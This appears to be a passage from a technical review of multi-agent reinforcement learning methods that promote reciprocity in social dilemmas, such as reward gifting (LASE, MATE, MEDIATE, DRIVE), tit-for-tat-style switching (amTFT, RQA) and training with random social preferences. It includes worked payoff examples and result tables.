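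Gifting requires a channel for transferring reward. If one agent sends another 0.5, the receiver's learning algorithm has to add 0.5 to the receiver's reward from the game, or the gift can't influence what the receiver learns. A designer who trains all the agents can build such a channel, but an agent that meets strangers, or partners that have finished learning, usually can't rely on one.

### Sharing rewards with helpful co-players

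Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, introduced LASE, an agent that gives away part of its reward on each step. It decides how much to give each co-player as follows:

1. One network turns the agent's own observation into a guess at what the co-player sees. A second network, which the agent trains on its own play, predicts what a player with that view would do.
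2. A third network estimates the agent's expected return, Q, given everyone's actions.
3. The agent combines the two to calculate the co-player's value influence on it, much as a Reciprocator does, and rescales this into a share.

The share of agent i's reward that goes to co-player j is:

wᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ π̂ⱼ(a′) Qᵢ(s, a with j playing a′)] / [(N − 1)(Qₘₐₓ − Qₘᵢₙ)]

The numerator is the value influence. In the denominator, N is the number of players, and Qₘₐₓ and Qₘᵢₙ are the returns i could expect if j took its most and least helpful actions. Dividing by the denominator caps each co-player's share of the reward at 1/(N − 1). The agent sets negative results to zero, so LASE withholds gifts from harmful co-players but never fines them.

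Suppose A, B and C play together, and A's expected return is 10. It would have been 6 if B had not cleaned the river, and A thought there was a 25% chance that B would clean. The baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, so B's share is (10 − 7) / (2 × 4) = 0.375. C took an apple that A wanted. If C had left it, A's expected return would have been 12, so C's share comes out negative and A gives it nothing. Suppose also that C gives B a quarter of its own reward. If A earns 4 on this step, B earns 0 and C earns 2, the accounts are:

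| | Earned from the game | Given away | Received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The gifts are zero-sum, since the three players have 6 in total before and after. An agent can give only from what it earns on that step, so B would have received nothing if A and C had not been eating while B cleaned.

The formula makes sense only if good outcomes bring positive rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhou and colleagues used, the reward for mutual cooperation is −1, so a LASE agent would pass a share of its loss to a cooperative partner. Kong and colleagues avoided this by using rewards of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator.

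#### Reliable partners receive less

As with Reciprocators, a predictable cooperator has no measured influence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that cooperates with probability p receives a share of 1 − p each time it cooperates, so a partner that always cooperates receives nothing. Gifts shrink as cooperation becomes more reliable, until they just offset the temptation to defect. With the payoffs above, this happens at a cooperation rate of about 83%, according to Kong and colleagues' equations. In their experiment, two LASE agents settled at about 93%.

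Kong and colleagues also tried a version that never adapts, because it treats all of a co-player's actions as equally likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner would therefore keep receiving half the agent's reward for cooperating, however reliable it was. In four-player Cleanup, this version raised the average gifting weight from 0.35 to 0.46, but learning was only slightly slower and total rewards only slightly lower. Predicting the partner's behaviour therefore seems to reduce how much reward agents give away more than it makes cooperation possible.

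In the Cleanup run that the paper details, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but the other three gave it some of their rewards. LASE agents scored 0.80 for equality, where 1 means equal rewards, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total. Equality scores need to be read alongside total rewards, since selfish learners scored 0.82 while earning almost nothing. In a larger version with eight players, LASE agents earned 56.5 in total, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish learners.

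### Thanking a partner and waiting for its answer

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) proposed MATE, a method in which agents send each other tokens that count as reward. Unlike in LASE, sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, and an agent only has to work out whether its own situation has improved, not who helped it.

MATE has two tests for improvement. The simpler one subtracts the agent's average past reward from its current reward. The other looks further ahead:

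MI = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

This is the usual estimate of an advantage. With either test, a result of zero or more counts as an improvement.

On every step, the agents go through two phases:

1. **Request.** An agent whose reward passes the test sends a token of fixed size x to each neighbour, meaning each agent it can currently communicate with.
2. **Response.** Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and applies the test to the sum. If the sum passes, it answers with +x, and otherwise with −x.

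The agent then learns from the sum of its own reward, the largest token it received and the lowest answer it got. Because only the lowest answer counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to make that term negative, even if all the others are satisfied.

Suppose x is 1 and two players in Zhou and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma have each been earning −1 by cooperating, with no tokens so far. One defects and gets 0, which is an improvement, so it sends its partner a token. The partner gets −3 from the game, and the token raises this to −2. That is still worse than its usual −1, so it answers with −1. The defector ends up with 0 − 1 = −1 and the partner with −2. If both had cooperated, each would have received a token and a positive answer, for a total of −1 + 1 + 1 = 1.

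Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) say in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the response phase lets agents penalise a partner that exploits them. Agents could not do this in earlier gifting methods because they could send only positive rewards.

A weakness of the test is that it compares an agent with its own past. Two players used to mutual defection get what they expect, so they pass the test and could start exchanging tokens. An agent also comes to expect the tokens it receives, so after a while the game's reward alone may no longer be enough to pass. Tokens therefore probably flow less steadily than the example suggests.

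### How large a token should be

The size of MATE's tokens has to suit the game. Tokens that are too small can't outweigh the gain from defecting. Phan and colleagues warn that if the tokens are much larger than the game's penalties, an agent may learn to "bribe" the others.

In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tested token sizes from 0 to 8 in Coins. A token of 1 worked well with two, four and six players, but failed when the researchers divided all the game's rewards by ten. With more players, the best size was about 1.5 and the range that worked was narrower. Tokens of 1 and 2 both worked when the two players used the same size, but they cooperated less when one used 1 and the other used 2.

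Their method, MEDIATE, keeps MATE's two phases but lets the agents set the token. Each agent starts at 0.1 and makes this adjustment after every batch of episodes:

change in token = 0.1 × (relative change in expected return) × |lowest reward so far|

If an agent's expected return rises from 10 to 12 and its worst reward so far is −2, its token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. In a game with rewards a tenth as large, it would grow by 0.004. The token can't fall below zero.

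The agents then agree on the average of their tokens without revealing their individual tokens. Each agent splits its token into random parts that add up to it and sends the parts to different neighbours. Every agent then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and from these sums the agents can learn only the total of all the tokens. In the "synchronised" version, agents start the next update from the agreed token, while in the "isolated" version each starts from its own.

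The final results, averaged over eight runs, were:

| | Coins, two players, rewards divided by ten: own coins | Coins, six players: own coins | Harvest: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | 50% | 16% | 1,220 ± 25 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 69% | 39% | 1,177 ± 20 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 97% | 41% | 1,232 ± 17 |
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 93% | 50% | 1,212 ± 20 |

MEDIATE's gain over MATE is clear with two players. With six players, both versions of MEDIATE had error margins of 16 points, so their lead over MATE is uncertain. In Harvest, MEDIATE did better than MATE but about the same as naive learners, so there is no sign that tokens helped.

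### Replacing tokens with reward differences

In January 2026, Altmann and colleagues removed the token altogether. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that passes the forward-looking test sends its neighbours the size of its reward. Each neighbour j answers with the difference between its own average reward in the current episode and the reward that agent i reported:

Δ = (j's average reward) − (i's reward)

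Agent i adds Δ to its reward, and agent j subtracts Δ from its own. If i has several neighbours, it adds only the lowest Δ. When a defector gets 0 and a partner it has been exploiting averages −3, Δ is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the partner with 0.

The next table compares what players learn from in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoff formulas in the DRIVE paper. For DRIVE, it assumes that each player's average matches its current payoff:

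| | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game alone | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| MATE, token of 1, game rewards × 10 | −8 | −1 | −29 | −20 |
| DRIVE | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| DRIVE, game rewards × 10 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

A token of 1 is just large enough to deter defection in the original game, but when the game's rewards are ten times as large, defecting again gives the higher return. DRIVE's incentives grow with the rewards. They also favour cooperation when the partner defects, unlike the matching and repayment rewards.

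The full swap requires sustained exploitation. If the partner has been cooperating and averages −1, a first defection gives the defector 0 − 1 = −1, about the same as cooperating. In general, an agent that reports its reward ends up with the average reward of its worst-off neighbour, before any adjustment for its own answers. In Coins, it therefore loses as much for picking up its own coin as for stealing one. Theft differs only because it lowers the victim's average, which then lowers the thief's later rewards. DRIVE, like inequity aversion, compares players' earnings rather than their behaviour.

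Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 40,000 episodes and published the results as learning curves. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

- They increased steadily to five times their original size.
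- They shrank to about 2% of it.
- They started at ten times the original size and rose in steps.
- They oscillated and faded, with a small constant added.

DRIVE maintained cooperation under the first three changes. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, remained effective only in Harvest with steadily increasing rewards, and in some of the other cases it did worse than naive learning. All the changes applied equally to every player, so these results don't show how DRIVE performs when rewards change for only some players.

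### Partners that take gifts and give none

Kong and colleagues tested LASE with partners that don't give gifts. In one Cleanup experiment, a LASE agent played with three fixed programs. It gave the most to the program that always cleaned, less to the one that moved at random, and the least to the one that only tried to collect apples.

In another experiment, the LASE agent played with three selfish learners that could receive gifts but gave none. A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. With the LASE agent present, one of the three selfish learners learned to clean, while the other two and the LASE agent ate apples. An agent trained to maximise the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. The LASE agent thus protected itself better than that agent did, but it alone gave gifts to the cleaner, and the two selfish eaters still benefited from the cleaning.

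In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LASE could even earn more than a selfish partner. Kong and colleagues don't report this pairing, but their equations suggest what would happen if neither player remembered earlier rounds. The LASE agent receives no gifts for cooperating, so it would learn to defect. It would still reward its partner for cooperating, and the partner would settle at a cooperation rate of about 83%, where each gift is worth 0.2. That just covers what the partner loses by cooperating with a defector, so the partner would average zero. The LASE agent would keep 1.0 of its 1.2 reward after each gift.

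A MATE agent can penalise only a partner that sends it a token, because the penalty is an answer to a request. A defector that never sends tokens therefore keeps its full payoff of 0. It may still have some reason to cooperate, since the MATE agent sends it a token when doing well. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better for that partner if the token is larger than 1. But the MATE agent gets no tokens or answers, so it has the incentives of a naive learner and may defect.

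Phan and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents broke the protocol or messages went missing. Under their formula, an agent can gain at most one token per step by ignoring negative answers, however many neighbours send them.

For DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues analyse such behaviour only in theory. If a defector doesn't report its reward, it keeps its 0 and the cooperator keeps its −3. They argue that the defector gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. This argument is unconvincing in the Prisoner's Dilemma because two cooperators exchange nothing under DRIVE, so a selfish agent that stays silent loses no benefit and has the same incentive to defect as in the original game.

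Larger groups help only when the defector reports its reward, because one honest neighbour is then enough to penalise it. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that defects and withholds its reports. A neighbour that answers falsely can also penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong, because DRIVE uses the lowest answer.

Altmann and colleagues report no tests of MEDIATE with uncooperative agents and say that these are still needed. An agent could, for example, enter a false token into the average. If two of three agents have tokens of 1.2 and the third enters 9.6, the agreed token is 4. The procedure that keeps tokens private would also make it hard for the other two to tell which agent had distorted the average.

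## Reciprocity without a reciprocity reward

An agent can reciprocate without being rewarded for reciprocity itself. A designer can train a cooperative policy and a hostile one, then write a rule for switching between them. A designer can also train agents in conditions where responding to a partner's behaviour earns them more reward from the game, and let them learn to reciprocate. Both approaches have produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is less evidence from larger games.

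### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

The agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), does its learning before it meets a partner. It plays against itself twice, once with each player maximising its own reward and once with both maximising the sum. This produces a selfish policy and a cooperative one. In a game with a partner, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and takes these steps:

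1. It compares the partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
2. If they differ, it estimates how much the partner gained: D = Q(s, actual action) − Q(s, cooperative action). Here Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on.
3. It adds D to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

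The agent punishes for k rounds, choosing k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is above 1. Suppose a partner defects once in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and this is enough to pass the threshold for punishment. It gains 2 by getting 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in each round of punishment, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If α is 1.5, the partner has to lose more than 3, so the punishment lasts two rounds. Over the three rounds, the partner gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, compared with 9 if it had cooperated.

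Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after k steps even if the partner is still defecting. A constant defector can therefore exploit it every third round in this example. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lengthening the punishment each time.

amTFT estimates the partner's gain, D, by simulating many copies of the game. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and D is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. A partner that takes a different but equally good route to its own coin gains nothing, so amTFT doesn't treat this as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defects permanently as soon as its partner departs from the expected action. When paired with each other in Coins, these agents scored 2 each, the same as two selfish agents, whereas two amTFT agents scored 63 each.

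The next table shows how amTFT did in Coins against partners with fixed policies:

| Agent | Cooperative partner's score | Selfish partner's score | Agent's score against the selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 68 | 109 | −56 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 | −14 |
| Selfish | −56 | 2 | 2 |

An agent paired with amTFT scores 33 more by cooperating than by being selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner beside a fixed amTFT agent, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more as a result.

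They also tested amTFT in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. The evidence is less clear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the summary table, amTFT's partner earns 2.5 more by cooperating than by being selfish, but in the full results the partner gets −4 either way.

### Why planning is hard to scale

Eccles and colleagues attribute amTFT's better results in Coins to its clearer response to defection. The comparison also favours amTFT because it had finished training before the selfish learner met it, whereas an imitator is still learning when the innovator first needs a reliable response.

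They expected amTFT to struggle in larger games because it needs a model of the game, a unique cooperative policy and a binary choice between cooperating and defecting. The need for a model may be the easiest to remove. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced the simulations with a learned estimate of Q. Cooperative players never steal, so their games contain no data on what stealing does. To get that data, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a training phase in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour. The resulting estimate was good enough to maintain cooperation, though it worked less well than simulation.

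A unique cooperative policy is harder to guarantee. If amTFT's cooperative policy for Cleanup assigns cleaning to a particular partner, amTFT could misclassify that partner as a defector when the partner eats, even if someone else is cleaning.

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to four players and to degrees of cooperation. Each agent trains a separate policy for every set of co-players it might help. To help a co-player to degree 0.7, the agent includes that co-player in the set with 70% probability.

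They tested these agents in a game where each player collects coins in its own room. A coin's owner gets 2 whenever anyone collects it, and a player loses 1 for collecting someone else's coin. In the circular version, A's room contains only B's coins, B's contains C's, C's contains D's and D's contains A's. A can help B, but B can't repay A directly. The agents therefore keep a graph of who is helping whom, and each limits its help to the amount it gets back through a cycle in the graph. Groups of these agents earned a total of 0.65 per step, compared with 0.06 for agents using ordinary tit-for-tat and 0.68 for unconditional cooperators.

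However, the agents had trouble recognising cooperation. When the program showed them who was cooperating, a player in the circular game gained about 0.15 per step by cooperating with them instead of defecting. When they had to infer this, the player lost 0.16 by cooperating, about as much as it would have lost with unconditional cooperators. The number of policies to train also doubles with each additional player.

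### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues proposed a way to learn the two policies during play, using only the agent's own reward. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), starts from the agent's own Q-function, which takes the state, the agent's action and the partner's action. It adds a second term in which the two actions swap places:

Q_C = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

Here a is the agent's action, b is the partner's, and b̂ is the response to a that the agent predicts from a model of its partner. The second term estimates what the agent would receive if it were in the partner's position. Subtracting this term instead of adding it gives a hostile policy, which is meant to reduce the partner's return.

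The Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. If α is 1, the prediction is correct and only the current round counts, the agent values its two moves as follows:

| Partner's move | Agent's move | Own payoff | Cooperative version | Hostile version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 |
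| | Defects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| | Defects | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative version prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it. When paired with a selfish learner using PPO, it earned 0.7 per round while its partner earned 3.7.

RQA relies on much the same change of perspective as the niceness network, so it also needs the players to be somewhat similar. They need the same actions and the same kind of incentives, but not identical payoffs. Two RQA agents still learned to cooperate when the researchers changed one player's payoffs but kept their ranking. The printed formula swaps the players' actions but not the state. In a game on a grid, the program would presumably have to swap the players' positions too, or the agent would value its partner's action as if the partner were standing where the agent is.

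#### Deciding when to switch

To avoid exploitation, the agent keeps a cumulative sum of its disappointments:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + expected value − actual value)

The expected value is what the agent would get if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. The actual value is based on what the partner did. If G passes a threshold, the agent plays its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets G and cooperates again.

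The term added to Q depends on the partner's predicted action, not its actual one, so it is the same in both values and cancels out. G therefore measures how much the agent lost from the partner's behaviour, whereas amTFT measures how much the partner gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperating agent adds 3 − 0 = 3 to G. With a threshold of 5, the agent would tolerate one defection and retaliate after two. Because G can't fall below zero, a partner can't offset later defections in advance.

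Both amTFT and RQA compare the partner's behavior with a cooperative standard, whereas a Reciprocator compares it with the partner's own habits. Under RQA, a constant defector therefore keeps adding to G. A constant cooperator keeps G near zero and gives the agent no reason to stop cooperating.

Switching let RQA and a PPO learner reach the joint reward of 5.99 out of 6 mentioned earlier. The pair also earned nearly the maximum of 8 in Stag Hunt, where two PPO learners earned 4. Results were weaker in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other player loses 2. The pair's total was 19.3 out of 20 when the RQA agent had trained in advance, but only 16.8 when it learned during play, compared with 14 for two PPO learners.

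#### When retaliation helps

In CleanUp-Lite, by contrast, the pair did slightly better when RQA cooperated unconditionally than when it retaliated (18 compared with 16). As noted earlier, the ranges overlap, but other measurements suggest how retaliation might have been counterproductive:

| | Two PPO learners | PPO with unconditional RQA | PPO with switching RQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples collected by the PPO learner | 40 ± 40 | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 |
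| Dirt removed by the PPO learner | 160 ± 40 | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 |
| RQA's successful zaps during training | – | 6,000 ± 5,000 | 12,000 ± 5,000 |

A zapped player can't act for five steps. The switching agent zapped its partner about twice as often as the unconditional agent did, and the partner cleaned somewhat more. But this punishment also reduces the supply of apples for both players, because a zapped player can't clean.

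Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation is less useful when the main difficulty is coordination. Their Stag Hunt results don't fully fit this conclusion. Coordination is the main difficulty in that game too, yet an unconditionally cooperative RQA agent and a PPO learner earned 6.7, less than the 8 they earned with switching.

A more likely difference is how hard cooperation is to discover. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, a learner only has to choose another move, and punishment quickly makes that move more attractive. In CleanUp-Lite, the learner has to discover that cleaning in one place makes apples grow in another, and a zap gives it little information about this. Retaliation should therefore help most when the partner can easily cooperate but gains by not cooperating, and when punishment doesn't stop it from contributing.

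### Training with random social preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trains agents without writing a rule for retaliation. During training, each agent receives a weighted average of its own and other agents' rewards, with new random weights in every episode. This changes the reward, but the change doesn't depend on how any agent has behaved. In the test, each agent's weight on other agents' rewards is zero, so the agents play the original game.

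At the start of a training episode, the program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may have only one member. It then draws each agent's weights on itself and on the others in its group, and scales them to add up to 1. Weights on agents in other groups are zero. Every agent observes the weights with random noise. It knows how noisy its own observations are, but not how much its partner knows.

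Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets −2. Cooperating costs a player 2 and gives its partner 4. If w is the player's weight on its partner's reward, it does better in a single round by cooperating when:

4w > 2(1 − w)

This is true when w is above one third. An agent that knew its weight and considered only the current round would cooperate above that value and defect below it, regardless of what its partner did.

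An agent that is unsure whether another agent shares its group has a reason to watch what the other does. In the two-player game, the players are in the same group in half of all training episodes. Suppose A can observe accurately whether they share a group, but B's observations are too noisy to tell. A's cooperation is then some evidence to B that they share a group, and therefore that A's reward counts towards B's own, while A's defection is evidence that they don't. B therefore does best by copying A's choice.

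Once some partners respond this way, even an agent that knows it is selfish can gain by cooperating, because its partner may cooperate in return. This probably explains why the behaviour persists in the test, where each agent knows that it cares only about its own reward but still can't tell what its partner knows.

#### What the uncertainty contributes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with each other and defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Selfishly trained agents always defected. Baker also varied the noise to find out what mattered:

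| Noise in the two agents' observations | Result |
|---|---|
| Different noise, with different amounts for each agent | Cooperation with each other and clear retaliation against a defector |
| Different noise, with the same amount for each agent | Cooperation with each other, but weaker retaliation |
| Identical noise | Mutual defection |

These results support the idea that agents learn to reciprocate because one may know something the other doesn't. When noise leaves both equally misinformed, neither has a reason to follow the other. Letting agents sometimes play against earlier versions of themselves also made reciprocity more stable.

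When three players took turns playing in pairs, agents learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others. They were less reliable at remembering reputations. After cooperating with one agent and watching it play a defector, they cooperated with the first agent up to 60 percentage points more often than with the defector in some runs, but only with frequent training against past versions of the agents.

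Baker also tested Oasis, a survival game with three players and enough food for two. Agents trained with random preferences died less often overall, but in some groups a single player accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. Two agents had formed a team and kept the third away from the food, which shows that reciprocity within a team can harm whoever is left out.

The agents also reached high group returns in Cleanup and Harvest, but uncertainty about preferences made no important difference there, and random preferences were enough even when everyone knew them exactly. Baker doesn't report how these agents treated a selfish player in either game, so their success isn't evidence that they had learned to reciprocate.

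### Cooperation from a variety of partners

A later paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), trained agents only on their own payoffs in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with no added rewards. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs whose probability of cooperating depended on the previous round. These probabilities were chosen at random. The agents could remember the whole game but were not told whom they were playing.

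The learners came to cooperate with each other. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers revealed the partner's identity or strategy at the start, or trained them only against another learner.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out how its partner plays and to adapt during the game.
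2. This makes it open to extortion, where a partner makes cooperation its best option but keeps most of the gains. A new learner trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to do this.
3. Two extorting agents push each other towards cooperation. When the researchers paired agents that had learned extortion, both became more cooperative.

As in Baker's experiments, an agent learns to respond to its partner because it doesn't know in advance what kind of partner it has. But unlike tit-for-tat, these agents will probably exploit a program that always cooperates, because their training against fixed programs rewards the best response to each one. The experiments also cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each move is clearly either cooperation or defection.

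### How these methods compare with reciprocity rewards

The methods differ in how they respond to a partner and in what they require:

| Method | Response to defection | Players in the experiments | What training requires | Degrees of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Sudden switch for a calculated time | 2 | Both players' rewards, and a simulator or an accurate Q | Only through how often and how long it punishes |
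| RQA | Sudden switch for a fixed time | 2 | Own reward, the full state, both players' actions, and players with similar roles | Only through how often it punishes |
| Random preferences | Whatever the agents learn | 2 to 5 | Everyone's rewards, and control over how the whole group trains | Possible, but nobody has measured it |
| Imitators | Gradual | 2 and 5 | Own reward, the innovator's states and actions, and interchangeable players (or a hand-coded metric) | Yes |
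| Reciprocators | Learned, with larger rewards for repaying larger debts | 2 | Both players' rewards and the full state | Yes |

Agents can learn reciprocity without a reward for it when they are trained with random preferences or varied partners, and designers can build it in, as in amTFT and RQA. A reciprocity reward is therefore unnecessary in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Switching has an advantage there because a selfish learner can easily connect the punishment with what it did.

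The case for reciprocity rewards is stronger in larger groups. Imitators got a selfish learner to clean the river in a five-player game, which none of the alternatives has been shown to do. RQA has no version for more than two players, and one would need a way to choose whom to punish and to avoid harming the rest. Baker's agents cooperated in larger groups, but every member had trained with random preferences. It is unclear whether they could teach a selfish newcomer to cooperate, since Baker tested them only against fixed policies in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

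Reciprocity rewards also make it easier to respond in proportion to a partner's behaviour. An imitator can clean a little less when the innovator does, whereas amTFT ignores small offences until they add up and then stops cooperating altogether. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by learning what counts as cooperation and then switching sharply between policies. RQA comes close to this for two players, but its results in CleanUp-Lite suggest that clear punishment is of limited use if the partner hasn't yet learned to cooperate.
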